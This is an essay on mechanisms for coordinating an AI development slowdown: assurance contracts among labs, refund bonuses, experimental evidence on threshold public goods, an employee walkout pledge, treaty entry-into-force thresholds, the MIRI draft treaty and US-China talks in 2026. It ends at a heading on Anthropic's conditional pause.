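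Schmidtz calls someone who refuses because they don't want the project an "honest holdout". If there are none, he argues, a unanimity clause is enough. If there are some and the organiser can identify them, the organiser can require unanimity among everyone else. If the organiser can't tell them from free riders, the project may need coercion, which forces some people to pay for other people's goals. In the AI case, an honest holdout might be a lab that thinks the risk of disaster is low. Schmidtz's objection to coercion seems weaker here, because a lab that keeps racing may put the others in danger, whereas someone who won't fund medical research only withholds help.

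The review points out a weakness in his solution for identifiable holdouts. If people expect a second contract that excludes those who refused the first, a free rider can pretend to be an honest holdout. Suppose one of the four labs thinks the other three will sign a separate agreement with probability *r* if it refuses. Refusing is then worth 4*r* + (1 − *r*), compared with 3 for signing, so the lab does better by refusing if *r* is above two thirds. The expectation would be reasonable, since the other three would get 2 each from a separate agreement and only 1 from racing again. A unanimity clause therefore works only if the labs believe that the organiser will not try again without them. The review suggests a binding take-it-or-leave-it offer, and notes that social pressure or the harm from delay might also persuade a free rider to sign.

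Members could instead keep some of the benefits for themselves. Tabarrok shows that if only signers can use the public good, everyone has a reason to sign, whatever the threshold. Labs can't keep outsiders from sharing in the safety of a slower race, but they could share security tools or research only with members. In the four-lab example, a members-only benefit worth more than 1 would make joining better than staying outside, even when three signatures are enough.

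### Paying signers if the contract fails

Requiring unanimity can also make the agreement fail just because labs expect it to. A lab that is sure another lab will refuse gets a payoff of 1 whether it signs or not. If signing brings even a small burden, such as legal fees or an awkward conversation with investors, the lab will refuse too. When every lab reasons this way, nobody signs.

Tabarrok's remedy is the dominant assurance contract, which pays signers if too few others join. An organiser offers a contract with a threshold of *K* signers. If fewer than *K* people accept, the organiser pays each of them a sum *F*. If *K* or more accept, each of them pays a price *S* and the organiser provides the good. Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017) gives an example in which a donor pays $80 towards something worth $100 to him. If the others also give, he gains $20, and if they don't,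 he gets his money back with a bonus.

In the four-lab example, a sponsor could promise 0.5 to each signer if the contract fails to reach four signatures. A lab that signs then gets 1.5 if another lab refuses and 3 if all the others sign, while a lab that refuses gets 1 either way. Signing is strictly better in both cases, so expecting others to refuse is no longer a reason not to sign. The payment, *F*, can be very small as long as it exceeds the cost of signing, and if every lab acts as the theory predicts, the sponsor never pays it.

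If three signatures are enough, the bonus doesn't remove the temptation to stay outside. When the other three labs have signed, the contract succeeds, nobody receives a bonus, and the fourth lab still prefers the 4 it gets by staying outside to the 3 it would get by signing.

Real labs also differ in how much they want a slowdown, and they know their own preferences better than the organiser does. Tabarrok models this by giving each person a private value for the good. If the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the group is large, a profit-maximising organiser requires about half of the group to sign, and the contract succeeds only half of the time. In another example, where the values of 100 people cluster around the middle, the organiser requires all 100 to sign and succeeds more than 99 percent of the time. A bonus is therefore most useful when labs already want roughly the same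 thing and only doubt one another.

Somebody also has to fund the bonus. If each of the four labs signs with probability 0.9, a sponsor of the unanimous contract should expect to pay about one bonus per contract offered. A government or a foundation could probably afford that if the bonus only has to cover legal costs. Compensating a lab for lost revenue would take a far larger bonus, but a lab whose contract has failed hasn't stopped work, so it has lost no revenue.

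### What people do in experiments

Experimenters study these contracts with threshold public goods games. Each participant receives some money and chooses how much to give to a group fund. If the fund reaches a set total, everyone receives a reward, including those who gave nothing. Rauchdobler, Sausgruber and Tyran (2009), in *Voting on Thresholds for Public Goods*, explain that a threshold turns the problem into one of coordination, because some equilibria now leave everyone better off. Participants in their experiment had only one attempt and often failed to coordinate.

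*Full Agreement and the Provision of Threshold Public Goods* (Alberti and Cartwright, 2016) reports that groups typically reach the total 40 to 60 percent of the time, even with practice. Recommending an equal split, the seemingly obvious solution, doesn't push success above 60 percent. An earlier paper, *Does the Endowment of Contributors Make a Difference in Threshold Public Games?* (Alberti and Cartwright, 2010), found that groups did relatively well when nearly everybody's full contribution was necessary, and also when members had plenty to spare. Groups in between had the most trouble, because giving was expensive but no single person was critical. The three-of-four contract puts labs in much the same position as these in-between groups.

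In their 2016 experiment, Alberti and Cartwright tested a stricter rule. Each of five group members had to write down what every member should give, and the group got its reward only if all five lists matched. Almost every group failed in the first round. The success rate rose to 56 percent by the tenth round, and to 67 and 73 percent by the end of two later sets of ten rounds. Groups that wrote the same kind of lists but didn't need to agree showed no comparable improvement, which suggests that giving each member a veto helped.

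This result is only partly encouraging for AI developers, who may get one or two attempts rather than ten. But the participants could not talk, and they failed at first largely because they wrote down different lists. Labs can negotiate a single text before anyone signs it, which should partly replace the practice rounds.

*The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund, 2011) describes another experiment, in which groups voted on how many members a coalition needed and participants then decided individually whether to join. Coalitions formed most of the time when the best outcome required everyone to join, but in just over half of the trials when half of the group was enough. In the latter case, coalitions of the efficient size formed in only 23 percent of trials, and everyone joined in 18 percent, although the extra contributions were wasted.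 The behaviour fitted a model in which some people dislike inequality so much that they will lose money to stop others from free-riding. The journal version, *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* (2015), reports that participants often deliberately blocked coalitions that would have been profitable for their members. A lab's managers might likewise block an agreement that allowed a hated competitor to keep racing.

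In *Not It*, McEvoy had members of groups of ten decide in real time whether to join a coalition or publicly opt out, and everyone saw each choice immediately. When the coalition needed six members, it formed in 62 percent of trials, and most of the first people to decide opted out, which left the cost to the rest. When it needed three, it formed in 96 percent of trials, and most of the first people to decide joined. But McEvoy also made joining cost much less in the version that needed three, so the difference in results may be due as much to the lower cost as to the lower threshold.

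Paying participants when a contract fails has worked well in the laboratory. Cato Unbound reports that such payments increased the provision of public goods in a 2017 experiment by Cason and Zubrickas. In Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026), Tabarrok says his later experiments with Cason and Zubrickas also succeeded. He invented the mechanism, so replications by others would be welcome. The stakes in all this work are also tiny compared with those of an AI company. Participants in Alberti and Cartwright's 2016 experiment, for example, earned an average of £6.13.

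### The temptation that remains

An assurance contract removes the fear of stopping alone, but not the temptation to cheat once it is in force. When all four labs have signed and slowed down, each gets 3 by keeping its promise but 4 by secretly racing. The four-lab example leaves this problem out because it assumes that somebody enforces the contract. Without enforcement, all four might sign, since signing would have no downside, and then race as before.

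Tabarrok likewise assumes that the organiser pays the bonus because the law requires it. In an AI agreement the promise to slow down lasts for months, so the signers must also be able to detect a breach and penalise it.

How much enforcement the labs need depends on their preferences. Tabarrok imagines townspeople who would never knowingly free-ride but don't know this about one another. They would still leave the dike unbuilt, because nobody wants to waste effort on a project that will fail, and the mayor's promise would be enough to get them all to work. The contract solves most of the problem for labs in an assurance game, which resemble these townspeople, but labs in a prisoner's dilemma also need the penalty.

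### Offers that grow with other offers

Under a simple assurance contract, a lab either does everything it promised or does nothing. In a graduated scheme, each party states how much it will do at each level of effort by the others. The simplest case is Alberti and Cartwright's example of someone who will give $15 if and only if everyone else does. Anthropic's waiting period can be seen as a graduated scheme with two levels, if Häggström is right that the company will wait longer once its competitors must wait too.

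A fuller schedule could have an entry for every number of participants. Suppose that labs A, B and C each submit this one:

| Other labs that wait at least as long | None | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Longest wait this lab will accept** | 0 weeks | 1 week | 4 weeks | 8 weeks |

An organiser collects the schedules and looks for the longest wait they support. If lab D refuses to take part, A, B and C each have two partners and wait four weeks. If D submits the same schedule, all four wait eight weeks.

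This gives D a reason to join that a fixed contract would not. Suppose, in the same proportions as the four-lab example, that a lab loses 2 units for each week it waits, while every lab, including that one, gains 1 unit of safety. If D stays outside, the others wait twelve weeks in total, so D gains 12 units. If D joins, it gains 32 units of safety and loses 16, for a net gain of 16. Under a fixed four-week contract, D would still gain 12 by staying outside but only 8 by joining, because its signature would not make the others wait any longer.

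Under this scheme, each lab may offer less than it would accept, hoping the others will do more. The economist Paul Samuelson described this problem with public goods in 1954, and Marginal Revolution quotes his remark that it is in each person's selfish interest "to give false signals". The organiser also needs a common measure of effort. Alberti and Cartwright argue that people tend towards equal amounts when they must agree on amounts, and towards equal proportions when they must agree on proportions. If the schedules list weeks, labs will probably converge on equal delays. If they list shares of computing power, the lab with the most computing power will give up the most. The choice of unit may therefore determine how the burden is divided before any lab has made an offer.

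### A pledge for employees

Individual employees could also sign. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal from May 2026, suggests an assurance contract among the people who build the models. Each signer would promise to "walk away from my work on AI model advancement" for at least *K* months if at least *N* employees of every frontier lab signed. The proposal leaves both numbers open. Signers could take leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research.

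A survey would first ask researchers whether any version of the pledge is acceptable to them. If one is, a secure website would collect signatures under real names and check that each signer works at a frontier lab. It would keep the names secret unless the pledge took effect, but would publish the number of signers at each lab, without identifying the lab, so that researchers could see the threshold approaching and prepare for it. The tentative list of labs is OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta AI, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

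The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* two months later made no promise to stop work. The proposal argues that a public count of conditional pledges would be stronger evidence of concern than an open letter, even if the pledge never took effect. That is true only if signers think the pledge might take effect. A researcher who is sure that one of the seven labs will fall short of the required number of signatures risks little by signing, and a large count would then be weak evidence of who would stop work.

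Requiring *N* signers from every lab gives the staff of each lab a collective veto. If each of the seven labs independently had a 90 percent chance of reaching *N*, the pledge would take effect 48 percent of the time. If the chance were 30 percent at each of the two Chinese labs, that figure would fall to 5 percent. According to the proposal, researchers in China may face government scrutiny and consequences beyond losing their jobs. This raises the question of whether a version without them would be worthwhile. Western researchers might refuse to sign that version because two competitors would keep working.

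Inside each lab, the pledge works more like the three-of-four contract. Once *N* colleagues have signed, another researcher can benefit from the slowdown without signing and keep being paid. Fifty absences might also halt a small team but barely affect a large one, so a share of each lab's capabilities researchers would be a better threshold than a fixed number, although harder to check in secret.

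Employers could dismiss researchers who walk out against instructions, and some researchers have too little in savings to go months without pay. Those on H-1B visas would have only 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor. Even signing is risky, because the website must confirm where people work without alerting their employers. According to the proposal, there is no completely safe way to authenticate a work email address.

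The pledge may also become less effective as AI takes over more of the work. Replying to a reader's comment, the author agreed that researchers may be running out of time to have a major impact. A walkout would still remove the people who choose research directions and judge results, but a company could continue more of its work without them than it could have a few years earlier.

Staff who change employers create a further problem. Under the proposal, signers should revoke their pledges when they leave the lab where they signed. If a lab has exactly *N* signers, a single departure takes it below the threshold, and the condition is no longer met for anyone. After the walkout starts, a signer could break the promise by joining a rival's capabilities team, and the proposal includes no penalty for this.

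A pause agreed by companies has the same weakness, because researchers who want to keep advancing capabilities may leave a lab that has paused for one that hasn't, and take what they know with them. In a three-of-four agreement, the lab outside would gain experienced staff as well as time. Employees paid largely in shares have a particular reason to leave, because a pause may lower the value of those shares. A lab can encourage people to stay by paying more in cash and by planning in advance which safety project each person would join. The signatories could also promise not to hire one another's staff, but such promises can violate competition law and would not bind the lab outside the agreement.

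## Treaties that start once enough states join

A contract among labs doesn't cover governments that run their own AI projects, and no single court could enforce it in both California and China. A treaty can cover more, because each government that joins agrees to restrain everyone within its borders. Like an assurance contract, a treaty usually has a participation threshold, set in its entry-into-force clause.

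Governments first agree on a text and sign it. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), signing only obliges a state not to defeat the treaty's purpose while it decides whether to join. A state joins by ratifying, often after a vote in its legislature. In the United States, two-thirds of the senators voting must approve. Each state sends its ratification to a depositary, often the UN Secretary-General, who counts them. Once the count reaches the treaty's threshold, there is a waiting period of weeks or months before the treaty binds the states that have ratified.

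If a treaty does not specify when it takes effect, the Vienna Convention's default rule requires every state that negotiated it to consent first, so any one of them can block it.

Negotiating and ratifying a treaty can be slow, which is a particular problem for AI. In Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), five Chinese scholars argue that AI would pass through several generations while governments negotiated a pause. States can avoid part of the delay because the Vienna Convention lets them apply a treaty provisionally before it takes effect. Two governments could start limiting training on the day they sign and ratify the treaty later.

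### Counting states, shares or names

To take effect, treaties have mainly required ratification by a minimum number of states, by states that account for a minimum share of the harmful activity, or by particular states. Some treaties combine these requirements.

| Treaty | Threshold | Time from opening for signature to taking effect | Important states outside at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | 50 states | 3 years 4 months | All nine nuclear-armed states |
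| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | 65 states | 4 years 3 months | Russia |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 11 parties with two-thirds of world consumption | 1 year 3 months | China, India |
| Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | 55 parties, including industrialised countries with 55 percent of that group's emissions | 6 years 11 months | United States |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | 55 parties with 55 percent of world emissions | 6 months | Russia |
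| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | 3 named states | 2 months | China, France |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 3 named states and 40 others | 1 year 8 months | China, France, India |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, 1996 | 44 named states | Still not in force | |

A treaty that takes effect once a set number of states join can start without the states whose activities it is meant to limit. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons took effect in 2021 without any nuclear-armed states, so it binds only countries that have no nuclear weapons. Fifty countries without a frontier AI developer could likewise bring an AI treaty into force without slowing AI development.

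A treaty that starts after a set number of ratifications can still push a reluctant state to decide. In October 1996 Hungary became the sixty-fifth state to ratify the Chemical Weapons Convention, which set the starting date as 29 April 1997. The US Senate had delayed action on the convention for years, but it approved it on 24 April, and the United States ratified the next day. If the United States had stayed out, it would have had no part in the new organisation's first decisions, and its chemical companies would have been exposed to restrictions on trade with members.

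A treaty can also require that the states joining account for a minimum share of the harmful activity before it takes effect, which ensures that some of the states responsible take part. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change based this share on industrialised countries' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990, of which the United States accounted for 36.1 percent and Russia for 17.4 percent. After the United States rejected the protocol in 2001, the remaining countries accounted for 63.9 percent, which was still enough for it to take effect. Without Russia as well, the share would have been only 46.5 percent, which was too low, so Russia had a veto.

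Russia used the Kyoto Protocol's need for its ratification to seek concessions, and the last lab needed for a pause could do the same. In 2001 negotiators nearly doubled the credit that Russia could claim for its forests. In May 2004 the European Union agreed on terms for supporting Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization, and President Vladimir Putin said this would help the protocol's chances. Russia ratified that November, which raised the ratifying states' share of industrialized countries' 1990 carbon dioxide emissions from 44.2 to 61.6 percent, above the required 55 percent. The protocol took effect in February 2005.

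The Paris Agreement also needed 55 parties and 55 percent of emissions, but it counted the whole world's greenhouse gas emissions. China and the United States, which together produced about 38 percent, joined on the same day in September 2016, and the agreement took effect two months later. The numbers in the threshold were the same as Kyoto's, so they can't explain the speed. A better explanation is that Paris lets each country choose its own target, which makes joining easier. Governments may reach a high threshold quickly when a treaty requires little of them.

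Requiring named states to join before a treaty takes effect guarantees that the essential ones take part, but gives each of them a veto. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty cannot take effect until the 44 states that took part in the final negotiations and had nuclear reactors have all ratified it. By 2024, 178 states had ratified it, including 35 of the 44. India, North Korea and Pakistan have never signed. India had objected during the negotiations to a clause that made the treaty depend on its signature. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States signed but did not ratify, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

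The longer the list of required states, the less likely a treaty is to take effect. If each state on the list independently had a 98 percent chance of ratifying, the chance that all 44 would ratify would be only 41 percent. With three states, it would be 94 percent. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground, required ratification only by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, and it took effect 66 days after it was signed. France and China stayed out and went on testing in the atmosphere. Their tests did limited damage to the treaty's members, but a state that kept building more powerful AI could undo much of the benefit of a pause.

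Drafters can weaken a holdout's veto by letting willing states go ahead without it. The Treaty of Tlatelolco (1967), which bans nuclear weapons in Latin America and the Caribbean, was to take effect only once every eligible state in the region had joined, but each state could waive that condition for itself. Most did so, and the treaty bound them from the late 1960s. Brazil and Chile ratified without a waiver and remained unbound until 1994. But a state that expects the others to go ahead without it has less reason to join.

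### Why states stay out, and what changed with ozone

An entry-into-force clause determines when a treaty starts but can't keep states in it afterwards. No world government can compel a state to join or stay, so in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) the economist Scott Barrett looked for treaties that could last without one. A treaty is self-enforcing in his sense if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

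A simple version of the model has ten identical states. A state that slows its AI development loses 7, and its slowdown is worth 2 to every state, including itself. Members of the treaty slow down only if doing so leaves them better off as a group. With three members, each would gain 6 and lose 7, so they don't slow down. A fourth member raises each member's gain to 8, which is enough for the treaty to take effect.

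| Members that slow down | Each member gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 8 |
| 5 | 3 | 10 |
| 9 | 11 | 18 |
| 10 | 13 | |

A treaty with four members is stable because if one left, the other three would stop slowing down, and the state that left would get a payoff of 0 instead of 1. A treaty with five members is unstable because a state that leaves gets 8 instead of 3 while the other four keep slowing down. The treaty therefore shrinks to four members, although all ten states would be better off if everyone joined.

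Fewer states stay in the treaty when each slowdown is worth more. If each slowdown is worth 4 to every state, two members are enough to make the treaty worthwhile, so only two stay, even though universal membership would have brought each state 33. If each slowdown is worth only 0.8, nine members stay, but universal membership would have brought each state just 1. Barrett found a similar pattern in his fuller model, where a self-enforcing treaty can have many members only when it improves little on what states would have done without it.

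Requiring all ten states to ratify prevents any state from benefiting from the others' restraint before the treaty starts, but it doesn't stop a state from leaving once the treaty is in force. If one left, the other nine would each get 11 by continuing and 0 by abandoning the treaty, so their threat to abandon it isn't believable. When Canada withdrew from the Kyoto Protocol in 2012, the other parties did not release one another from their promises.

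The Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer restricted trade with states that did not join. Members had to stop importing the chemicals from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect. Later, they also had to stop exporting the chemicals to non-members and stop importing their products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. Each state that joined therefore left non-members with one fewer market.

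In the ten-state example, suppose each member's trade ban lowers an outsider's payoff by 1. The table gives one state's payoff once a treaty is in force among the others.

| Other members | Join | Stay out, no trade ban | Stay out, trade ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 8 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| 6 | 7 | 12 | 6 |
| 9 | 13 | 18 | 9 |

The trade ban makes joining the better choice once six other states have joined, whereas without it staying out is always better. If the treaty also needs six ratifications to start, a state never loses by ratifying. The sixth state to ratify gets 5 instead of 0, every later one gains by joining, and earlier ones lose nothing while they wait. The ban turns a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, and the threshold removes the risk of going first. Barrett reached a similar conclusion in *The Strategy of Trade Sanctions in International Environmental Agreements*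 (1997), where a believable threat of sanctions could sustain full cooperation without being carried out.

The threat has to be believable, though, and a trade ban also hurts the countries that impose it. Members of the Montreal Protocol had good reason to enforce theirs, because it stopped production from moving to non-members. They also gave developing countries ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, a fund to help pay for it. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and by 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined. Ozone was an easier problem than AI, partly because substitutes for the chemicals turned out to be fairly cheap.

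### A threshold that fits AI

For AI, a threshold based only on the number of states that join would be close to useless, because so few countries matter. The industry is highly concentrated, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt work on superintelligence. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all of the machines needed to print them. The leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers between them.

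Computing power seems the natural counterpart to emissions for setting a treaty's threshold, but the 55 percent figure used in Kyoto and Paris would work badly. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) found that the United States had about 75 percent of the computing performance in its dataset and China about 15 percent. The United States could therefore meet a 55 percent threshold alone. The threshold would have to exceed 85 percent to make China's ratification necessary, which would have the same effect as naming both countries as required parties.

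The list would also be less reliable, because the shares change as countries build data centres, and a state could hide chips or dispute who controls the chips it rents abroad. The Kyoto and Montreal negotiators avoided some of these arguments by using figures from a past year. An AI treaty could do the same, but those figures would soon be out of date. Naming the United States and China is simpler. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also required other states to ratify, and requiring a small number of other ratifications for an AI treaty could bring in countries that make chips or the equipment for them.

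Even if only a short list of states must join before a treaty takes effect, the United States and China could each still block it. Drafters could reduce this problem by setting different thresholds for different duties. For example, reporting large data centres and sharing safety tests could begin once any five states join, while limits on development would wait for both the United States and China. The willing states could then do useful work in the meantime, and little of it would reward a state for holding out.

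### The MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues drafted a full treaty of fifteen articles. It would halt progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades, by banning large training runs, tracking AI chips and restricting some research. They think the halt must be global because a partial one would not last. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcement elsewhere, the next country would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

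The draft puts the United States and China in charge as the first members of an Executive Council that decides by consensus. Each can veto what the treaty's technical body does, and the council may admit other members later. Every other country can join the treaty, and only council members pay for its regular budget. Ordinary members can only recommend amendments, which take effect as soon as the council agrees on them.

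This arrangement keeps the number of vetoes small and allows the treaty to adapt quickly. But countries such as India or France would have to accept whatever changes two rivals agree on. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that powerful states will join only if joining suits their security and economic interests, and they leave the council's final membership to negotiation.

None of the draft's fifteen articles sets a threshold for entry into force, although several deadlines depend on that date. For example, members would have 120 days from then to find their larger clusters of AI chips and move them into declared facilities. If negotiators adopted the text as it stands, the Vienna Convention's default rule would require every negotiating state to consent before the treaty took effect, so any one of them could block it. The rest of the draft suggests an obvious remedy, which is to start the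 treaty once the United States and China have both ratified it and let other states join afterwards.

Taiwan needs separate treatment, since it makes most of the chips but Beijing would object to its joining as a state. Scher and colleagues point to nuclear weapons, where Taiwan isn't a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but regards itself as bound by the treaty's principles and admits international inspectors under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

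### How the draft treats outsiders

The draft's rules for non-members resemble the Montreal Protocol's but go much further. Members would normally refuse to sell non-members AI chips or chipmaking machines, and would need permission to sell them any other chip made with 28-nanometre or more advanced technology, including the processors in phones and laptops. Non-members could still rent computing power in members' monitored data centres, though Scher and colleagues suggest that members could withdraw that access too. Members could buy chips from one another with a presumption of approval and keep using existing AI systems.

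For most countries this would be a strong reason to join, because they can't make advanced chips themselves. It is a weaker reason for the two countries whose participation matters most, since the United States has the leading chip designers and China has a growing chip industry. Scher and colleagues therefore rely on these two joining because they fear superintelligence, and use trade to bring in everyone else.

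The offer of more chips could still influence China. The United States already restricts sales of advanced chips to China, so threatening to withhold them adds little, but a treaty that lifted the restrictions would give China a lot. According to an Anthropic policy paper cited by The Decoder, Huawei's output would amount to only 4 percent of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Under the draft, China could buy more chips but would have to keep them in monitored facilities. Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". Keeping the controls protects the American lead if talks fail, but it also rules out what may be the most valuable thing the United States can offer.

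The draft also authorises members to take "Protective Actions", from cyber sabotage to military strikes on data centres, if there is credible evidence that any state, member or not, is trying to build superintelligence. Except in emergencies, they must first try measures such as sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council. Members agree not to retaliate against one another for such actions.

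States outside the treaty make no such promise, and it can't take away their rights without their consent. Many governments would also reject the draft's claim that self-defence allows a strike before any attack. Barrett's test of credibility also applies. Members might carry out a threat against a small country, but a threat to bomb data centres in a nuclear-armed state is much harder to believe. Scher and colleagues reply that states that understood the danger would act this way anyway, and that stating the rules in advance makes misunderstanding less likely.

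In Barrett's model, leaving a treaty is as serious a problem as never joining. Under the draft treaty, a state that wants to leave must give twelve months' notice and, during that time, destroy its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment or move them out of its territory. A state that complied would lose most of the advantage of leaving, so a government that has decided to race to develop AI has little reason to comply. Scher and colleagues cite North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. They mention stronger options, including switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's chips, but leave them out of the draft.

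### How much time a lead can buy

If China won't join, Amodei's view that authoritarian states must not build AI first implies that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, he called the argument that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed itself down "absolutely correct". Anthropic also argued in its policy paper that democracies must lead in AI and should not squander their advantage in computing power.

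With a lead of six months, the figure Scher and colleagues use, the United States could stop for six months, or work at half speed for a year, before China caught up. Either would gain less time than the extra year or two that Amodei wants, so a slowdown within that lead would probably be too short unless democracies could lengthen the lead or China also slowed down.

The AI Futures Project argues that China would slow down somewhat even without agreeing to. Chinese companies learn from American models by distillation (training a model on another model's outputs), and they can also steal algorithms and the models themselves. If American progress slows, they have less to copy. The essay *America First* proposes measuring how much of each foreign release depends on what American models have already shown publicly.

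That measurement would matter a lot. The table shows how long China would take to catch up if the United States were six months ahead and some share of China's progress depended on progress at the American frontier.

| Share of China's progress that depends on the US frontier | United States stops | United States works at half speed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 months | 12 months |
| Half | 12 months | 24 months |
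| Three-quarters | 24 months | 48 months |

If half of China's progress depended on American work, the United States could stop for a year, the lower end of what Amodei wants. These figures are generous. Chinese companies could keep learning from existing American models after work on new ones stopped, and they would have less left to copy as they drew closer. *America First* calls the idea speculation. It also suggests that labs might slow releases more than internal development. That would help preserve the American lead but do little about recursive self-improvement, which happens inside the labs.

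Tighter security and export controls could also lengthen the American lead. According to The Decoder, Anthropic says Chinese labs are close to the frontier partly because they use smuggled chips and American computing power accessed through data centres abroad. Cutting off this supply might give the United States more time to slow down, but it could also persuade Beijing that American talk of safety is a way of keeping China behind.

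Other critics question whether the lead is worth so much. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. A country might lead in only some capabilities, or for only a few months. Bauschard asks how a small advantage in models would become military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also count. If AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh those factors, he sees no reason to assume that the United States would still control it.

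The likelihood of losing control matters most for a treaty because it determines whether the two governments are in an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, a treaty would need penalties strong enough to deter two great powers from breaking it.

### Whether China would join

Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, thinks China is unlikely to join a global pause and that no such pause can be achieved without it. He notes that Anthropic's June essay never mentions China. In his view, Beijing has shown some interest in safeguards, but mainly to reduce the American advantage. He still believes companies and governments should attempt a collective effort.

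The scholars at Fudan University are just as doubtful, for reasons that apply to both countries. They argue that no state is inclined to restrict its own capabilities, and that military contracts are moving American AI work onto classified networks that outsiders can't inspect. They also find Anthropic's call for a global pause on safety grounds less credible because the Financial Times reported that the company sent engineers to help the US National Security Agency design offensive cyber operations.

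They also object that no pause could cover all the thousands of start-ups and academic groups working on AI. This objection is less convincing, because a pause at the frontier needs to cover only those with enough chips to work there, and the supply of chips is highly concentrated. The objection would be stronger if researchers found ways to build dangerous systems with far less computing power.

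The Chinese government has publicly been more favourable to cooperation than these scholars, who don't speak for it. During his visit to Washington in September 2026, President Xi Jinping said that AI must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that at a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, while President Donald Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI.

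Xi gave up little by calling for restraint, because China is behind in AI and he did not offer to limit training. But his statements make it harder for American developers to assume that China would refuse limits. In November 2026, Washington opposed international limits more openly than Beijing did.

### What the two governments did in 2026

At the September summit, the US and China agreed to set up a channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. They also established a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after Trump's preferred term for AI, to discuss the technology's risks and benefits. A White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced both measures, and Beijing did not immediately comment. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), the governments also agreed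 to speed up work on crisis communication between their militaries. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Trump was reluctant to go further at the time because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release as the next step, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also wanted the dialogue to prevent misunderstandings between the two systems.

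Nine days later in Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They discussed superintelligence but not how to define it. BigGo Finance also reported that the United States had tightened limits on chip exports to China just before the meeting. BigGo Finance is a news aggregator, so its account is weaker evidence than the White House document.

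None of these steps requires either country to slow down, but they could reduce the doubt that drives an assurance game. If an AI system built in one country accidentally attacked networks in the other, a direct channel would let the first government explain that it was an accident. Shared testing methods would help both governments recognise the same dangers. The United States and the Soviet Union set an encouraging precedent in June 1963, when they agreed to set up a hotline less than two months before signing the Partial Test Ban Treaty. But they had already been negotiating about nuclear tests for years.

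Scher and colleagues sketch a gradual route to their treaty. The two countries would start with declarations and information sharing, then set up secure channels between officials and agree to notify each other before their largest training runs, and then negotiate limits. By late 2026 the two governments had agreed on the channel but had not announced a duty to notify. Such a duty would test their intentions better, because each would have to reveal something about its most advanced work, whereas an incident channel requires almost nothing of them until something goes wrong.

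## Triggers based on what a model can do

Once enough developers or states have joined an agreement, they need a trigger for the slowdown. One option is to start it when a model becomes able to do something dangerous. A developer that promises this makes an if-then commitment. The commitment specifies a dangerous capability, a test for it, and the safeguards that a model with the capability needs, and it requires a stop until those safeguards are in place.

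For example, the capability might be significantly helping someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon. Testers could give the model to such people and see how much further they get than a similar group without it. If the model helps a lot, the developer needs filters that block dangerous requests and security that keeps thieves from copying the model. Until both are in place, the developer cannot release the model, and under a stricter commitment it must also pause training.

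Developers who disagree about the danger can still sign the same if-then commitment, because one that thinks its models are far from the threshold expects to give up nothing, and one that expects to reach it next year gets a commitment to stop in time. But as a model approaches the threshold, its developer has more to lose by keeping the commitment, and will be tempted to rewrite it if it made the promise only to itself.

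### How Anthropic's promise to pause became conditional

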